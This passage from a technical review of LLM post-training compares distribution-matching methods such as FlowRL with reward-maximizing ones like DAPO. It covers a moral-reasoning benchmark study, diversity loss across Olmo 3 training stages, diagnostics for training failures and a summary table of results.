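Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, tested FlowRL on moral dilemmas. They expected it to do well because these seem to allow many good answers. FlowRL's first author, Xuekai Zhu, co-wrote this study, so it isn't fully independent, but its conclusion goes against FlowRL.

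The researchers used MoReBench, which scores responses against human-written criteria. One part has everyday dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The reward is the weighted share of good criteria a response meets minus the weighted share of bad ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Judging every training response with GPT-5 would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate it. Its judgments matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the everyday dilemmas but only 69% on the theory questions.

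They compared FlowRL with four reward-maximizing methods. Two of these, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, are refinements of the same general approach as PPO and GRPO. The scores for a single response were:

| Training | Everyday, Qwen2.5-7B | Everyday, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
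| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

In every column, DAPO beat FlowRL, and FlowRL beat both PPO and GRPO. Changing the details of the reward-maximizing method, from GRPO to DAPO, therefore helped more than switching from GRPO to FlowRL's distribution matching.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the result arises because good moral answers resemble one another more than good math solutions do. They took 500 high-reward responses to each question and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, math solutions formed several separate clusters, while moral answers mostly formed one. In a further example, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++ each gave two responses, and all six listed the pros and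 cons and recommended an honest, constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

This explanation is plausible for the reward they used, but six maps are weak evidence, and this kind of map can distort distances. The reward may also have caused the similarity, because a checklist that gives credit for considering each stakeholder encourages every response to cover the same points, whatever people think about the dilemma.

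The scores also can't show whether variety is useful. Zhang and colleagues report the average over eight responses as a test of repeated sampling, but that average estimates the same quantity as the score for one response, with less noise. A model gets no credit for offering eight different defensible answers. The study has no data on how people divide over the dilemmas and doesn't measure how close FlowRL came to its target. It supports using DAPO to get a high score on this benchmark, a much narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

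### Where post-training loses diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures diversity at each stage of training. Its results show how much diversity a reference model may have lost before preference training starts, though it doesn't test any distribution-matching method.

The study covered 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. The Think models first learned from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and then learned from a broader set of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

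| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Story win rate against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | 100 | 56 | – |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | 93 | Over 97 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 80 | Over 97 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 | 50–61 | About 50 |

For the Think models, nearly all the loss of variety came from imitating examples. A KL penalty toward such a model would preserve proportions that are already narrow. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct models, which had more left. The training data and the order of training both differed, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one method.

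Win rates for news summaries rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% for the Think and Instruct models. RL-Zero's outputs stayed varied, but its stories were no better than the base model's, probably because its rewards didn't cover creative writing. These results don't establish a fixed trade-off between quality and variety, since the models were also trained on very different data.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this part by measuring diversity among correct responses only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of the lost variety was among correct responses. The share that remained was 57–64% for math, 38% for one programming test and under 10% for another.

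Losing variety among correct answers made repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Think model's GSM8K accuracy by 0.4 points and the base model's by 24, partly because the Think model had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

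Different diversity measures can move in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues stress that neither kind of measure shows which viewpoints have disappeared. A model can give widely varied answers and still never express a particular minority's opinion.

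### Signs of failure

Nonsense text can come from the target or from training. To tell which, an evaluator can compute the ratio of policy(y) to the target weight of y for both nonsense and ordinary responses. If the ratios are similar, the policy is following its target, and the target gives nonsense too much total weight. The remedy is to strengthen the reference term or narrow the set of allowed responses. If the ratio is much higher for nonsense, training has missed the target.

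Growing response length suggests that the objective rewards each extra token, as an entropy bonus summed over a response does, or that dividing by length has distorted the target. Responses that all stop at the length limit are a clear warning. Longer answers can be useful in reasoning tasks, so the test is whether the match and the quality are still good among responses of equal length.

An unstable Z shows up as sudden jumps in the size of the gradient. In the FlowRL run that Liu, Xu and colleagues examined, the jumps began at step 106, so a short trial run would have missed them. Wang and colleagues fit a small network to their estimates of Z before training the policy, check it on prompts it hasn't seen, and then freeze it. If freezing Z this way stops the jumps, the learned Z was probably responsible.

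One outcome may dominate for several reasons. The target itself may be nearly 100/0, which the evaluator can calculate from the reward gap and β. The sampling filter may be removing the minority answer, or the reference model may produce it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Repeating the run with different random seeds helps narrow down the cause. If every run settles on the same outcome, the likely cause is the target or the reference model's bias, whereas random drift during training is more likely if the outcome varies between runs.

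### The methods side by side

The results in this table use different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Target | Closeness to target measured? | Result | Cost in quality | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional preference matching | Softmax of the reward among likely texts | Yes, on pairs, against the reward model | Divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (Llama, β = 1) | Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 | 1.3B, 7B |
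| Soft Preference Learning | Reference^(β/α) × exp(r/α) | No | Hard GSM8K problems solved in 128 tries rose from 48.8% to 58.3% | First-try success on easy problems fell from 34.2% to 24.3% | 7B |
| DPG | Reference reweighted to 50% women | Yes | Share of women rose from 7.4% to 36.7% | Diversity barely fell; no human ratings | 117M |
| f-DPG | Reference reweighted to equal regard for two religions | Yes, with four divergences | Ratio of scores rose from 0.677 to 0.801 | Depends on the divergence | 117M; other tasks up to 1.5B |
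| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | Correct proofs in the reference model's proportions | Only through coverage | Most theorems solved in 256 tries | Fewer problems became easy than with GRPO | 7B |
| MARA | Equal probability for all good responses | On a choice between 1 and 2 | Many runs came close to 50/50 | None seen in reward on chat prompts | 1.7B, 3B |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | Proportional to reward | On random numbers | KL fell from 3.37 to 0.0000975 | Hardly applies to single numbers | 6B |
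| GDPO | Mix of reference model and comparisons | No | Diversity of 69.0, against 35.3 for DPO | Win rate of 43.7%, against 51.8% | 1.3B, 2.7B |
| FlowRL | Reference × exp(r/β), distorted by length | Only on an artificial target | Math average of 48.4, against 38.3 for GRPO (32B) | None against GRPO; behind DAPO on moral reasoning | 4B to 32B |
| GFlowRL | As for FlowRL | Only on an artificial target | Math average of 40.9, against 32.5 for GRPO (7B) | None against GRPO | 7B to 235B |
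| Inverse probability scaling | Outcomes in proportion to reward | In a grid game | Error fell from 0.028 to 0.003 | Few different routes to each outcome | 4B on language puzzles |
| MaD-RL | Chosen shares of languages | Yes, by counting | Jensen–Shannon of about 0.006 with the reverse KL reward | Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 8.5 points | 4B |
| Outcome reward for stated distributions | Distribution given in the prompt | Yes | Total variation fell from 0.589 to 0.376 | Almost none in general knowledge | 1.5B |
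| Supervised training on surveys | Survey percentages | Yes | Distance of 0.094, against 0.138 for the best prompt and 0.031 for a fresh human sample | Hardly applies to option letters | 70B |
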